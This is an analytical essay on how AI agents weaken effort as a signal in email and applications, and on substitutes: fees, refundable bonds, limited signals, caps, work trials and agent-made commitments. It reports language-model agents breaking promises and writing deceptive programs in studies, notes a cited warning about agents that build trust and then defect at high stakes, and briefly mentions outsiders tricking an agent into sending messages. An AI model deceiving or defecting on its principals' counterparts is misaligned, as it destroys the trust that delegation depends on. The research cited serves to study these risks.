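A reader's attention is also a signal, and some readers now withhold it from messages they think AI wrote. *Why I am not reading your AI-generated email* (Blekhman, 2026) describes how a professor's recruiting changed within a year. He asks people who want to join his laboratory to send an informal email, and he now regularly gets 20 a day, almost all of which he believes AI wrote. He can't bring himself to read those, mainly because the senders spent no time writing them. His estimate of how many AI wrote is an impression, and the recruiters in the Dutch experiment who had to guess which letters were AI-assisted did no better than chance.

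An agent could address some of Blekhman's complaints, for instance by checking a candidate's claims against her CV. But it could not easily tell him whether she knows that her own agent has put his laboratory on its list. And if his agent read her email in his place, she would not have his attention, which a serious candidate presumably wants as well as an answer.

People take a quick response as a sign of interest. In spoken conversation, the gap between turns is typically about a fifth of a second, which is possible only if the listener is anticipating what comes next. *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* cites evidence that people enjoy conversations more and feel closer to their partners when the gaps are shorter. In *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers*, people who listened more attentively also responded faster,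 though the link was modest.

Email allows much longer gaps, but *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) notes that how quickly people reply still affects what others think of them. It also notes that people answer fewer messages, and more briefly, as they receive more. A prompt, full reply from a busy person was therefore good evidence of priority. Daniel Angus, a communication scholar, similarly describes office email as a way to signal responsiveness and collegiality as well as pass on information.

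Agents weaken this evidence because they can reply at any hour without their principal's attention. 9to5Google reports that Anthropic's Claude can now send a Gmail reply that its user hasn't seen, although the user still has to ask for it. Agents also make silence harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* describes a workplace agent that looks at every message in a channel and usually says nothing. A colleague who gets no response can't tell whether a person or only an agent considered her message.

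Siegler (2026), in *Blame My AI Agent*, jokes that "my AI agent didn't flag this for me" will replace "the dog ate my homework" as an excuse. He still writes his own emails, but after a few months of testing agents he has largely stopped checking his inbox and relies on their lists of what needs an answer. When Anthropic previewed its Claude Duet agent in October 2026, CBS News described rival agents from Meta and OpenAI as already popular with consumers.

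Silence is weaker evidence of indifference when an agent may have failed to flag the message. Suppose half of the engineer's contacts value her work and half do not. Those who value it leave 5% of her messages unanswered, and the others leave 50%. If she gets no answer, the chance that the contact doesn't value her work is 91%. If everyone's agent also fails to flag one message in five, whoever sent it, that chance falls to 71%. She has less reason to take offence, but an indifferent contact can also blame his agent. She would learn as much as before from a reply the contact wrote himself, but nothing about him from one that any agent would have sent automatically.

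The excuse becomes less convincing with repetition. An agent that overlooks one message in five at random will miss three in a row less than 1% of the time. But its mistakes are unlikely to be random, because it learns what matters from its principal's instructions and habits. If it keeps passing over a colleague's messages, that is most likely because its principal used to ignore them too.

Using AI to deal with someone's messages can come across as effort rather than indifference. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) reports interviews with people who had asked AI for advice on their own conversations. A few thought it insincere or perfunctory when others did the same, but most thought it showed that the other person was trying. One woman nearly cried when she found out that her mother had asked AI how to talk to her. The interviewees were probably more tolerant of the practice than most people,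 since they did it themselves. The mother's case also differs from the use of an inbox agent, because she used AI to give her daughter more attention and an inbox agent lets its principal give less.

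## The view that payments, limits and checks can replace effort

A reader who can no longer judge senders by the time they put into a message can instead ask for something an agent can't multiply at will, such as money, one of a few permitted requests, or a day's work under supervision. On this view, effort was just one wasteful way of making senders choose between recipients. Nobody else can use the forty minutes the engineer spent writing, whereas a fee would go to someone who can spend it. But each substitute reveals something different about the sender, and each excludes some people the reader would have liked to hear from.

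### Charging for messages

Long before AI could write email, the computer scientists Dwork and Naor (1992) suggested in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* that a sender's computer should have to solve a moderately hard problem before a message goes through. One version uses square roots modulo a prime. If the prime is 23 and the recipient's system sets the number 13, the sender's computer must find a number whose square leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. One answer is 6, because 36 is 23 plus 13. With a very long prime, finding the root takes many multiplications, but checking it takes only one.

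Lecture slides from the University of San Francisco (2017) list the requirements for such a problem. It must be moderately easy to solve, its answer must be easy to check, and solving many at once must not reduce the work per problem. The last requirement deters bulk mail. If each message takes ten seconds of computing, a million messages keep one computer busy for almost 116 days. But the engineer's sixty messages take only ten minutes, and she can do something else while the computer works. The hydrologist could set a problem that takes hours, but that would give senders with fast computers an advantage, and he might as well ask for money.

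A small payment has the same weakness. Bill Gates once suggested postage of a penny or less per email. That would burden someone sending millions, but the engineer could still write to all sixty hydrologists for at most sixty cents. In the earlier example about senders' interest, a fee of 4.50 would separate keen senders from indifferent ones even if an agent paid it with its principal's money, but no fee would show a sender's ability.

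Even a substantial fee is hard to interpret if money means more to some senders than to others. Suppose 100 people want to meet the hydrologist, of whom 20 are rich, 20 are poor and 60 have ordinary means. A quarter of each group is keen, and the rest are indifferent. A keen sender with ordinary means would pay up to 10, and an indifferent one up to 4. Rich senders would pay three times as much, and poor senders a third as much.

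If everyone had ordinary means, a fee of 4.50 would attract only the 25 keen senders. With these differences in wealth, 35 senders pay it, including 15 rich senders who don't much care, so only 57% of those who pay are keen. The five keen senders who are poor stay away. Raising the fee doesn't help, because indifferent rich senders would pay up to 12, more than keen senders of ordinary means would pay. A fee above 12 leaves only the five senders who are both rich and keen.

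### Bonds that senders can get back

A refundable payment can reveal whether a sender expects the recipient to value her message, which a flat fee can't. In *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006) proposed an "attention bond", a sum set by the recipient that a sender must risk to deliver a first message. She gets the money back if he is satisfied with it.

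The proposal is meant to improve on both taxes and filters. A tax of 2 on every email would stop a message worth 1 to its sender and 6 to the hydrologist, but not one that is worth 5 to its sender and wastes 8 units of his time. With a bond of 8, the sender of the helpful message can write without losing anything, and the other sender has good reason not to write. A filter would block a recruiter's message that wastes 1 unit of the hydrologist's time but is worth 5 to the recruiter, although both would be better off if the recruiter paid him 2 to read it. *Information Asymmetry and Thwarting Spam* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2004), which presented an earlier version of the proposal, therefore argued that a bond can sometimes leave recipients better off than even an ideal filter. The same argument applies to an agent that reads everything perfectly for the hydrologist.

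The earlier version also shifts attention from what a message contains to what its sender knows. Suppose two senders each value having the hydrologist read their message at 3. One has checked that her problem fits his work and expects to get her bond back nine times out of ten. The other hasn't checked and expects it back one time in ten. With a bond of 5, the first expects to lose 0.50 and the second 4.50, so only the first writes, whereas a flat fee would deter both or neither.

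A bond is therefore good evidence that the sender believes her message is relevant, but weaker evidence of how much she wants an answer, because someone who is sure of a refund risks little. The engineer's agent is good at finding hydrologists whose work fits her problem, so if it sends sixty messages with bonds of 5, she puts up 300 but expects to lose only 30. Each hydrologist learns that she thinks he could help, but not whether she would rather meet him than the other fifty-nine.

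Bonds also depend on honest recipients, since anyone who can keep a forfeited bond gains by calling a useful message a nuisance. Lim (2008), in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam*, pointed out that spammers often send mail from hijacked computers, so the money at risk may belong to somebody else. An agent with access to its principal's bank account creates a similar risk if an outsider can trick it into sending messages.

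### A few marks of special interest

Giving every sender the same small number of priority marks avoids favoring wealthier senders, as payments can. Suppose a sender writes to 20 people and may mark two of the messages as important. Without marks, each recipient has a 10% chance of being one of her top two choices. If she marks honestly, that chance rises to 100% for the two marked recipients and falls to zero for the rest. An agent can write all 20 messages in seconds, but it still has only two marks to place. With ten marks, a marked recipient would have only a 20% chance of being among her top two.

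The American Economic Association has run such a system since 2006. As Coles, Cawley and colleagues (2010) describe in *The Job Market for New Economists*, candidates can express special interest in up to two employers before the main round of interviews in January. University departments receive more good applicants than they can interview, and may pass over strong candidates who seem unlikely to accept an offer.

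The association advises candidates to mark departments they like that would probably interview them with a signal but not without one, which may not be their two favourites. A candidate whose favourite department will interview her anyway does better by marking her fifth choice. The 100% in the example is therefore an upper limit. If only half of all marks went to top-two choices, a marked recipient's chance of being one would be 50%, still five times what it was without marks.

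Candidates who sent these signals were more likely to get interviews. However, Lee and Niederle (2014), in *Propose with a rose*, note that this finding comes from a small number of candidates who chose to answer a survey, and that it doesn't fully account for how strong they were or where else they had applied. Lee and Niederle collected better evidence from two online dating events in South Korea in 2008. The 613 participants could each ask up to ten people for a date. Every request used the same ready-made note, so nobody could show interest by writing well. A randomly chosen fifth of participants could attach a virtual rose to eight of their requests, and the rest could attach one to two of theirs.

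A rose made the recipient 3.3 percentage points more likely to accept, a relative increase of 20%. The relative increase was more than 50% when the sender came from a more desirable group than the recipient, according to an index that the dating company hid from members. This fits the economists' reasoning, because a signal should help most when the recipient would otherwise doubt that the sender is serious. Participants chose who got their roses, which could have distorted the comparison. But Lee and Niederle had at least as much information about each sender as the recipients did, and people who happened to be given eight roses to send also got more dates than those given two.

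Many participants used their roses badly. About a third of the men and more than two-thirds of the women sent requests without a rose while they still had roses left, and about 30% of roses went to highly desirable people, who didn't respond to them. An agent could give better advice, but if all agents sent roses where they were most likely to succeed, recipients would learn more about how the agents rated their principals' chances and less about whom the principals preferred.

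### Signals in medical training

The largest body of evidence on limited signals comes from applications for American medical residencies, the hospital posts in which graduates train as specialists. For the 2021 intake, otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine) began giving each applicant five signals of preference to send to programmes. Applicants received interview offers from 58% of the programmes they signalled and 14% of the others, according to *Impact of Preference Signals on Interview Selection Across Multiple Residency Specialties*.

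Most specialties have since adopted signals, and some offer both stronger "gold" and weaker "silver" signals. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC, 2026) reports how often a typical programme interviewed applicants in the latest round.

| Specialty | American MD graduates: signal / no signal | International graduates: signal / no signal |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesiology (gold signal) | 67% / 1% | 15% / 0% |
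| Internal medicine (gold signal) | 62% / 11% | 24% / 1% |
| Family medicine | 78% / 49% | 12% / 4% |
| Orthopaedic surgery | 26% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Internal medicine with psychiatry | 40% / 45% | 0% / 0% |

Signals don't account for all of these differences. Applicants may signal programmes where they already have a good chance, and AAMC doesn't control for everything else that programmes consider. The last row, where signals seem to make no difference, covers only 13 programmes. Still, a gap between 67% and 1% is hard to explain unless many anaesthesiology programmes hardly consider applicants who haven't signalled them.

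International graduates gain much less, because a signal can show an applicant's interest but can't resolve a programme's doubts about her training. The same number of signals also helps some applicants more than others. In family medicine, where everyone gets five, the rates in the table imply that an American MD graduate who uses all five has a 99.9% chance of at least one interview, compared with 47% for an international graduate, if each decision is independent. Applicants with poor odds everywhere need many attempts, which a limit prevents.

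A signal's meaning also depends on how many signals each applicant can send. Hatley, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Changing Signaling Volume Impacts the Importance of Away Rotations*, analysed surveys of otolaryngology applicants, whose allowance rose from 7 signals in 2023 to 25 in 2024. In 2023 the average applicant signalled about one in twelve of the programmes she applied to. In 2024 she signalled more than half, so a signal showed little more than that she preferred a programme to those she hadn't signalled. A missing signal became more informative. By 2024, 95.5% of successful applicants had signalled the programme they joined, according to *Analyzing Otolaryngology Signaling Match Trends Between 2018‐2024 With Other Surgical Specialties*.

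When programmes mostly ignore applicants who don't signal, a large allowance of signals works much like a cap on applications. In the surveys, the average number of applications per person fell from 78.5 to 46.9 when the allowance rose to 25. This doesn't always save readers work, though. *Inaugural year of preference signaling in im subspecialty fellowships* reports that directors of programmes that train doctors in subspecialties found signals useful for identifying real interest but didn't think they had less to review. It also cites evidence that a quarter of programmes in haematology and oncology read only the applications that come with a signal.

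### Capping the number of requests

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funds medical research, responded to AI-written applications by capping submissions. For deadlines from 25 September 2025, it accepts at most six applications per calendar year from each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project. Ohio State University's *Annual limit on applications and AI use in grant proposals* explains that the cap covers renewals and resubmissions as well as new proposals, but not training grants. According to WashU's *NIH Policy Notice* (2025), the agency had noticed a growing number of investigators submitting many applications, some possibly written with AI, and worried about the strain on its reviewers. It also stopped considering applications that AI had substantially developed, a rule that is much harder to enforce than the cap.

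Total applications have kept growing. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 for the May 2026 funding round and more than 35,000 for January 2027, before small businesses had applied. In most meetings, review panels will discuss only 30 to 35% of applications, instead of the usual half. NIH first shortened its reviews to clear a backlog from the 2025 lapse in government funding, but it now gives the number of applications as its reason for continuing.

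These figures show the limits of a cap on each person, which restrains only people who would otherwise have exceeded it. If 10,000 researchers go from one application a year to two, reviewers get 10,000 more to read and nobody comes near the limit of six. The figures don't show that the cap failed, because the total might have been higher without it. Reviewers also learn little from the cap about how much an investigator cares about a particular proposal. They would learn more from a cap of one, but it would also prevent a productive researcher from submitting her second-best idea, which might be better than most people's best.

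Caps and marks both require somebody to count what each person sends. The economists' association and the medical colleges run central systems in which each candidate has one account. Without such a system, the engineer's agent could tell all sixty hydrologists that each had received one of her two marks.

### Letters alongside a supervised trial

Neither marks nor caps show ability, so a reader who wants to know a sender's ability has to check it. In the fuller version of Vaccari's model, applicants can give evidence of ability through a letter, which AI can help with, and a supervised work trial, which it can't. The employer can offer only limited trial time. Vaccari assumes that able applicants have a greater relative advantage in the trial than in the letter, whether or not they use AI to write the letter.

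In the earlier example of ability, the evidence had to be something a less able applicant would need at least 10 units of effort to imitate. Suppose each unit of trial takes a less able applicant 1 unit of effort and an able applicant only 0.2. An able applicant who wants to set herself apart with the least effort will use all the available trial time first and make up the rest with her letter. If the full trial would take a less able applicant 6 units of effort, imitating the letter has to take the other 4.

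| Longest trial available | Letter quality needed by hand | Able applicant's total effort by hand | Letter quality needed with AI | Able applicant's total effort with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | about 91 | about 9.1 |
| 6 units | 2 | 3.2 | about 36 | about 4.8 |
| 10 units | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With a trial of 6 units, the employer can still identify everyone correctly after AI arrives, but able applicants put in about 50% more effort than before, nearly all of it on much better letters. A trial of 10 units makes the letter unnecessary, so AI makes no difference.

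Cheaper AI doesn't necessarily reduce the resources wasted on proving ability. In Vaccari's model, competition between companies with identical tools can lower prices to the cost of computing. The employer can then tell applicants apart, but imitation is also cheaper, so more resources in total go into proving ability than when a single company sets prices that also let the employer tell everyone apart.

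### How a longer trial can reveal less

Vaccari shows that more testing can leave the employer less well informed, because the company that sells the writing tool may respond by serving different customers. In his example, a single company sells the tool, 95% of applicants are able, and being recognised as able is worth 1 more than being recognised as less able.

Without a trial, able applicants need impressive letters to stand out. The company earns most by selling them help, and the employer can tell everyone apart. Suppose a regulation then requires the employer to offer a trial that takes a less able applicant 0.9 units of effort. Able applicants now need their letters to account for only the remaining 0.1, so they buy much less help. The company then earns more by improving its tool for less able applicants and selling it to them, which lets them send the same letter as everyone else.

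Less able applicants can also complete this trial, though with more effort. If everyone submits the same evidence, the employer treats each applicant as average, which is worth 0.95 more to a less able applicant than being identified as less able. She is therefore willing to spend 0.90 on the trial and 0.05 on the letter, including what she pays for the tool. An able applicant would gain only another 0.05 by standing out. The company can make standing out unprofitable by charging a high membership fee and little for further use, because subscribers could then cheaply match any letter that wasn't far better than theirs. The employer would then learn nothing about who is more able from either the trial or the letters.

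This result can occur only if the trial takes less able applicants less than a full unit of effort, since a trial that takes them a full unit always separates them from more able ones. The example is also constructed, so it proves that more testing can reduce information but not that this is likely. It requires a company that can set its own prices and has a reason to design them around this particular trial. Several companies sell general-purpose AI assistants, and none is likely to change its prices because one profession has lengthened its work trials. A bought letter and extra effort would also be less likely to get someone through a trial that many less able people failed outright. An employer who could foresee the company's response would not choose the longer trial, so the risk arises mainly when somebody else sets the requirement.

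### Who can provide hard evidence

Medical students can prove themselves through an away rotation, a period of supervised work at a hospital they hope to join. In the surveys that Hatley and colleagues analysed, the odds of ending up at a particular otolaryngology programme were about twelve times as high for applicants who had done a rotation there, and about four times as high for those who had sent it a signal. Only 28% of applicants responded, and part of the difference may reflect their own preferences, since people tend to do rotations where they already want to stay. But a rotation lets a hospital see how well applicants work and how much they are willing to give up to be there.

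Few students can provide much of this evidence, because they can usually fit in no more than four rotations. A rotation costs $1,537 on average and can cost as much as $5,500, so poorer students face the same disadvantage as they would under a fee. Signals partly make up for this. After the signal allowance rose to 25, the advantage of a rotation was a little over half what it had been before signals existed, which suggests that applicants had found another way to show interest in places they couldn't visit.

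Recommendations can help some of the newcomers who lose out when employers rely on work histories. In Knowledge at Wharton, Kessler describes an experiment in which he and Sara Heller gave randomly chosen young people a short letter of recommendation from their summer job supervisor. The letter raised employment by 4.5% over the next year and earnings by 4.9% over four years. Kessler argues that it doesn't matter whether AI writes a recommendation, as long as the former employer stands by it. This gives recommendations an advantage over cover letters, because the information comes from the supervisor's willingness to vouch for someone. But these young people had already found a summer job and impressed somebody there, so letters like these leave out anyone still looking for a first employer.

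Kessler also recommends meeting in person, since an applicant who has coffee with an employee for an hour, or travels to an interview she could have done by video, can't use that time for anything else. An agent can arrange sixty such meetings but can't attend them for her. A visit may also be the only one of these substitutes that suits an apology, where a fee or an official mark of special regret would seem absurd. Meeting in person works against people who live far away or can't easily get away, such as a parent with no childcare or an applicant who would need a visa.

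Meetings also take up the time of the person choosing. The hydrologist could use marks or bonds to narrow the sixty senders to three, then ask those three for a short call about their data before deciding whom to meet.

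## The view that agents can make commitments more credible

Once the hydrologist has decided whom to meet, he still depends on her turning up. On one view, he can rely on her promise if she would be worse off staying away, even if she isn't sincere. This is why tied hands, which penalize her for breaking a promise, can support it, while sunk costs, which she has already borne whatever she does, can't. An agent can help because she can give it money to forfeit if she stays away, or instructions that she can't take back. He may be able to read those instructions before relying on them.

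### A representative who cannot concede

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* traces the idea to work that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1956 and 1960. A player who lets a representative act for her under instructions that nobody can reverse has committed herself to those instructions.

Suppose the engineer's city wants the hydrologist to carry out a flood study. The study is worth 10,000 to the city, and he would do it for anything above 6,000. Any price in between suits both sides, so each has a reason to hold out for a better one. The engineer sends a human representative who may pay at most 6,500 and can't reach her before the offer lapses. Arguing with the representative can't get the hydrologist more than 6,500, which is still better for him than no contract. If the engineer had made the same offer herself, he could have asked for 8,000 and expected her to pay, since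 the city would still be 2,000 better off.

The representative may privately think the offer is stingy, but his opinion makes no difference. The danger is that both sides can do this. If the hydrologist also sends someone, with orders to accept no less than 9,000, the two representatives will fail to make a deal worth a combined 4,000 to their principals.

A promise can work the same way as a demand. In the earlier example, a cancellation charge of 5 kept the engineer to her Thursday meeting. If her agent already holds the 5 and must pay it to the hydrologist when she misses the meeting, he doesn't have to trust her to pay it either.

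### Why the other side must see the instructions

A limit on what her representative may pay does the engineer little good if the hydrologist can't see it. The representative can say that he may pay only 6,500, but any buyer's representative would say that, whatever his real instructions. So the hydrologist considers what the engineer would sensibly have told her representative in private. If the hydrologist insists on 8,000, her best secret instruction is to pay it, because a gain of 2,000 is better than none. The hydrologist therefore holds out, and the engineer does no better than if she had negotiated herself.

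Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, reached this conclusion in general terms. Secret contracts with representatives can't serve as commitments if everyone knows both that some contract would solve the usual problems of employing a representative and that principal and representative have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz added that these conditions typically don't hold. A company may pay its sales staff by volume just to keep them working, but this also gives them a reason to cut prices. A rival who knows how such companies usually pay can expect the price cuts without seeing the contract.

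An AI agent doesn't need a commission to keep working, so its principal has no reason to write the kind of contract that creates a commitment by accident. AI agents are therefore closer than human representatives to the case in which secret instructions don't commit anyone.

Visible instructions can support cooperation as well as win concessions. Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai showed in 1991 that when representatives play a game once under contracts that both sides can see, a wide range of outcomes can become stable, including cooperative ones that the principals could not have sustained by playing for themselves.

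But the engineer must also be unable to change the instructions after showing them. She could show the hydrologist a limit of 6,500 at nine o'clock and phone her representative with a higher one at ten. If the hydrologist expects that call, he'll wait for it. Schelling's device works because the representative is out of reach, whereas the principal of an AI agent can always edit its instructions in seconds or replace it. To commit herself through an AI agent, the engineer has to give somebody or something else control over those changes.

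### Programs that read each other

Computer programs are one way to make instructions both visible and fixed. Suppose the engineer and the hydrologist each hold river data that the other could use. Sending the data takes 2 units of effort and is worth 5 to the recipient. Each gains 3 if both send their data, and nothing if neither does. But whatever the other person does, each saves 2 by not sending. In this situation, called a prisoner's dilemma, two self-interested people who deal with each other only once will both withhold their data, although both would prefer the exchange.

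In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which each side submits a program, and each program can read the other before it acts. Both sides might submit this one:

*If the other program is an exact copy of this one, send the data. Otherwise, keep it.*

Two copies of the program recognise each other and both send, so each side gains 3. If the engineer submits anything else, the hydrologist's program keeps his data and she gains nothing at best. Neither side can do better by switching programs, which makes the pair what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. The engineer can't show one set of instructions and use another, because the hydrologist's program reads the same text that runs on her behalf.

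Requiring an exact copy makes the arrangement fragile, because two programmers who had the same idea but chose different names for a variable would get no exchange. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) therefore proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other side's program and copies its response. Suppose the probability is 5%. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. At each layer, the program has a 5% chance of sending the data without simulating further, so the chain ends after about 20 layers on average, and every layer above copies the decision to send. A program that never sends gets the other side's data only 5% of the time, which is worth 0.25 on average, compared with 3 for cooperating.

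*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes another solution, a program called FairBot that cooperates only if it can prove that the other program would cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, mathematical logic allows each to find this proof, even though the condition sounds circular.

### What an AI agent would have to disclose

These programs are a few lines long, whereas an AI agent's behaviour depends on a language model, its instructions, its memory, and the tools and accounts it can use. The hydrologist's agent would have to know about all of these. It would also need assurance that the same combination will still be running when the promise falls due, and that the engineer can't overrule it. Some processors can sign a statement of exactly which software they have loaded, which is called remote attestation. The statement contains a fingerprint of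 the files that changes if anyone alters a single character, so an outsider can detect a substitution without reading the files.

Two agents with the same fingerprint could cooperate as Tennenholtz's copies do, but the engineer and the hydrologist are unlikely to give their agents identical instructions. Each agent then has to work out from the other's text what it will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies* uses language models as approximate interpreters to do this, which gives weaker assurance than a proof. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that even if a principal has committed to fair dealing, her agent's interpretation at the moment of acting decides whether the commitment holds. It also describes agents that build up trust and then defect when the stakes are highest, which a few trial runs would not reveal.

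The text can also be designed to mislead its reader. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for games in which each side could read the other's code. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative and others deceptive.

Disclosing everything would also weaken the engineer's bargaining position. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested agents that negotiated refunds, bills and sales for a simulated principal. A simple rule-based agent obtained on average 70% of the possible gain above the worst terms its principal would accept. When Liu had the agent state those terms in one added sentence, the gain fell to zero. This is close to a worst case, because Liu had programmed the other side to exploit any limit it learned, which real counterparties often don't do.

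Schelling's representative also states a limit, and his principal profits from it. The agent in Liu's test revealed what its principal would really accept, whereas the engineer chose a limit of 6,500, far below what the study was worth to her, and bound herself to it. To commit herself without revealing what she would really accept, she should disclose the binding instruction and keep the rest of what her agent knows private.

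She could do this with a short program, separate from the agent, that holds her deposit of 5 and pays it to the hydrologist if she doesn't come. He would only have to read and trust that program, even if her agent were unpredictable about everything else. But the program has the same weakness as the attention bonds, because somebody still has to tell it whether she came, and if that is the hydrologist, he gains 5 by saying she didn't.

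### Contracts that agents write for themselves

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can negotiate binding arrangements of this sort. Two agents, Red and Blue, try to cross a board of sixteen squares from one corner to the opposite corner. To enter a square, an agent must give up a chip of that square's colour. Each agent starts with two green chips for neutral squares, and the rest of its chips are only its own colour. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that doesn't scores nothing.

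In the main version, the agents can't swap chips directly. Each can only promise to pay for a certain number of the other's later moves, and it may refuse when the time comes. An agent that has already secured its own route has no selfish reason to keep its promise. The engineer is in the same position on Thursday, when she has found something better to do and the hydrologist has kept the afternoon free.

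The researchers ran six models (GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two versions of Llama 4 and two of Qwen 3) on 80 boards, with each model playing against a copy of itself. Without contracts, the agents broke 32% of their promises on average. Haiku broke 1%, and the smaller Qwen model broke 94%.

Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate one of three types of contract before the first move. In a tile contract, the agents agree which squares each will supply the chips for, another model turns the agreement into structured data, and both sides approve it. The game then transfers the chips automatically, and an agent that has run out of the chips it owes scores zero. A plain-language contract also settles who supplies chips for which squares, but it consists of the negotiation itself, and a judge model decides at every move whether the agreement applies. In a points contract, each agent promises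 the other a share of its points for finishing.

| | No contract | Tile contract in code | Plain-language contract | Points contract in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint score, as a share of the maximum | 77% | 89% | 75% | 78% |
| Games in which both agents finish | 60% | 79% | 57% | 62% |
| Voluntary promises broken | 32% | 29% | 33% | 30% |

The last row supports the view that commitment doesn't need sincerity. With tile contracts, the agents broke their remaining voluntary promises about as often as before, so they had not become more trustworthy. But they made 38% fewer such promises, and more agents reached the goal. The smaller Qwen model, which broke promises most often, improved its joint score from 52% to 82% of the maximum. The larger Llama model already scored 97%, so it had little room to improve. The smaller Llama model was also unreliable, breaking about half of its promises,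 but it gained nothing from contracts.

In another version of the game, where agents swap chips immediately, tile contracts raised the joint score only from 81% to 84%. The smaller gain is unsurprising, since an immediate swap leaves little opportunity to break a promise.

The plain-language contracts apparently failed because agents took a partial agreement for a complete one. On boards where each agent needed two chips from the other, both kinds of contract covered an average of 1.3 squares per agent, so the agents still had to make further deals. Agents with plain-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many further deals as agents with coded contracts. When they turned down a deal, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time, compared with 74% for agents with coded contracts. Both agents finished in 46% of the games with plain-language contracts, compared with 61% of the games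 without any contract. The judge made only 3 mistakes in 1,155 approved moves, so its errors don't explain the failures.

Binding terms don't always benefit both sides. On half of the boards, only Red could finish alone. Tile contracts raised Blue's average score on those boards by 68% but did not significantly change Red's, so Red had little reason to sign. Red did better when it bargained over points. Take-it-or-leave-it offers there were associated with an average net gain of 7.4 points for Red, much as Schelling would have expected. Playing Red, GPT-4.1 gained a net 12.9 points when the two sides could see each other's position and 5.1 when they could not, which gives Blue another reason to disclose as little as possible.

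The models are well behind those available in late 2026, and all except GPT-4.1 played each board only once under each type of contract. A more basic limit is that everything the agents could owe each other was inside the game, where the software could take it. Software can also take the engineer's deposit, so a contract can make her pay for staying away on Thursday, but no software can make her come.

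### When people carry out what their agents agreed

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes people carrying out deals that their agents had made. In December 2025, the company invited 69 employees in its San Francisco office to buy and sell their belongings through agents. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price. The agents then advertised goods, negotiated and closed deals in the company's Slack workspace without consulting the employees again. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the owners later brought in the goods. Two agents also arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, and the visit took place.

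This shows that people will carry out agreements they never saw in advance. But 186 is the number of deals the agents agreed, not the number completed, and the participants had other reasons to keep their word. They worked in the same office and would have had to face any colleague they let down. One of them told Claude that he wanted people to think of him as nice and not as a haggler. The typical item sold for $12, so few had much to gain by backing out. They also had little chance to withhold payment, because Anthropic paid each participant's $100 budget afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. Strangers would not share an office or have an employer holding the money.

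The experiment also shows the risks of letting an agent bind its principal without asking. One participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. In parallel markets where Anthropic assigned some people a weaker model, a weaker agent sold a broken bicycle for $38, while a stronger one sold it to the same buyer for $65. People with weaker agents got worse deals on average but rated them just as fair. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, which fits poorly with the theory of strategic delegation, in which a representative's strength comes from its instructions.

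For *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, Anthropic asked employees in six offices to bring a book to give away. Agents chatted with each person for five minutes, then traded the books on their behalf. Each participant also ranked ten books, and the agents put 61% of the pairs in the same order as the participants did, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. As in the first experiment, the choice of model affected negotiation outcomes more than the instructions did.

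An agent that orders so many pairs wrongly shouldn't be able to make promises that its principal can never escape. Even when agents are reliable, a charge for backing out can be better than an unbreakable promise. Suppose the hydrologist loses 5 if the engineer misses their meeting, and the meeting is worth 2 to the engineer. If she must pay him 5 for missing it, she will miss it only when something worth more than 7 to her comes up, such as dealing with a flood on her river. He is then no worse off, and she is better off. If she could not cancel, she would have to attend the meeting despite the flood. The charge also limits the damage if her agent booked the wrong hydrologist.

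### When the law holds a principal to an agent's promise

Courts can impose a penalty that the parties did not arrange themselves. Older law already addresses whether a machine's agreement can bind its user. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 text that nearly all US states have adopted, recognises contracts that electronic agents form with each other even if no person reviewed the terms. Anthropic wrote in *Project Deal* that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet", which is true of rules made specifically for today's agents.

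The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It is a template for national legislation and has no legal force until a country enacts it. It lets the parties agree on who an automated system's actions are attributed to. If they haven't agreed, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to carry them out. An unexpected action can still bind that person, unless she could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. If the hydrologist's agent offered the 8,000 flood study for 80, the engineer could hardly insist on that price. If it offered the study for 7,000 when the hydrologist had hoped for 8,000, he would probably have to do it for 7,000.

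The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, although the airline's policy ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt C$650.88, roughly the discount he had expected.

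Moffatt won because the airline had carelessly given him wrong information and he had relied on it, so the decision doesn't establish that a chatbot's promise is a contract. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts. The case involved a company's own chatbot speaking to a customer. Somebody whose personal agent makes a promise to a stranger is in a different position, though she would have trouble arguing that the agent alone was responsible.

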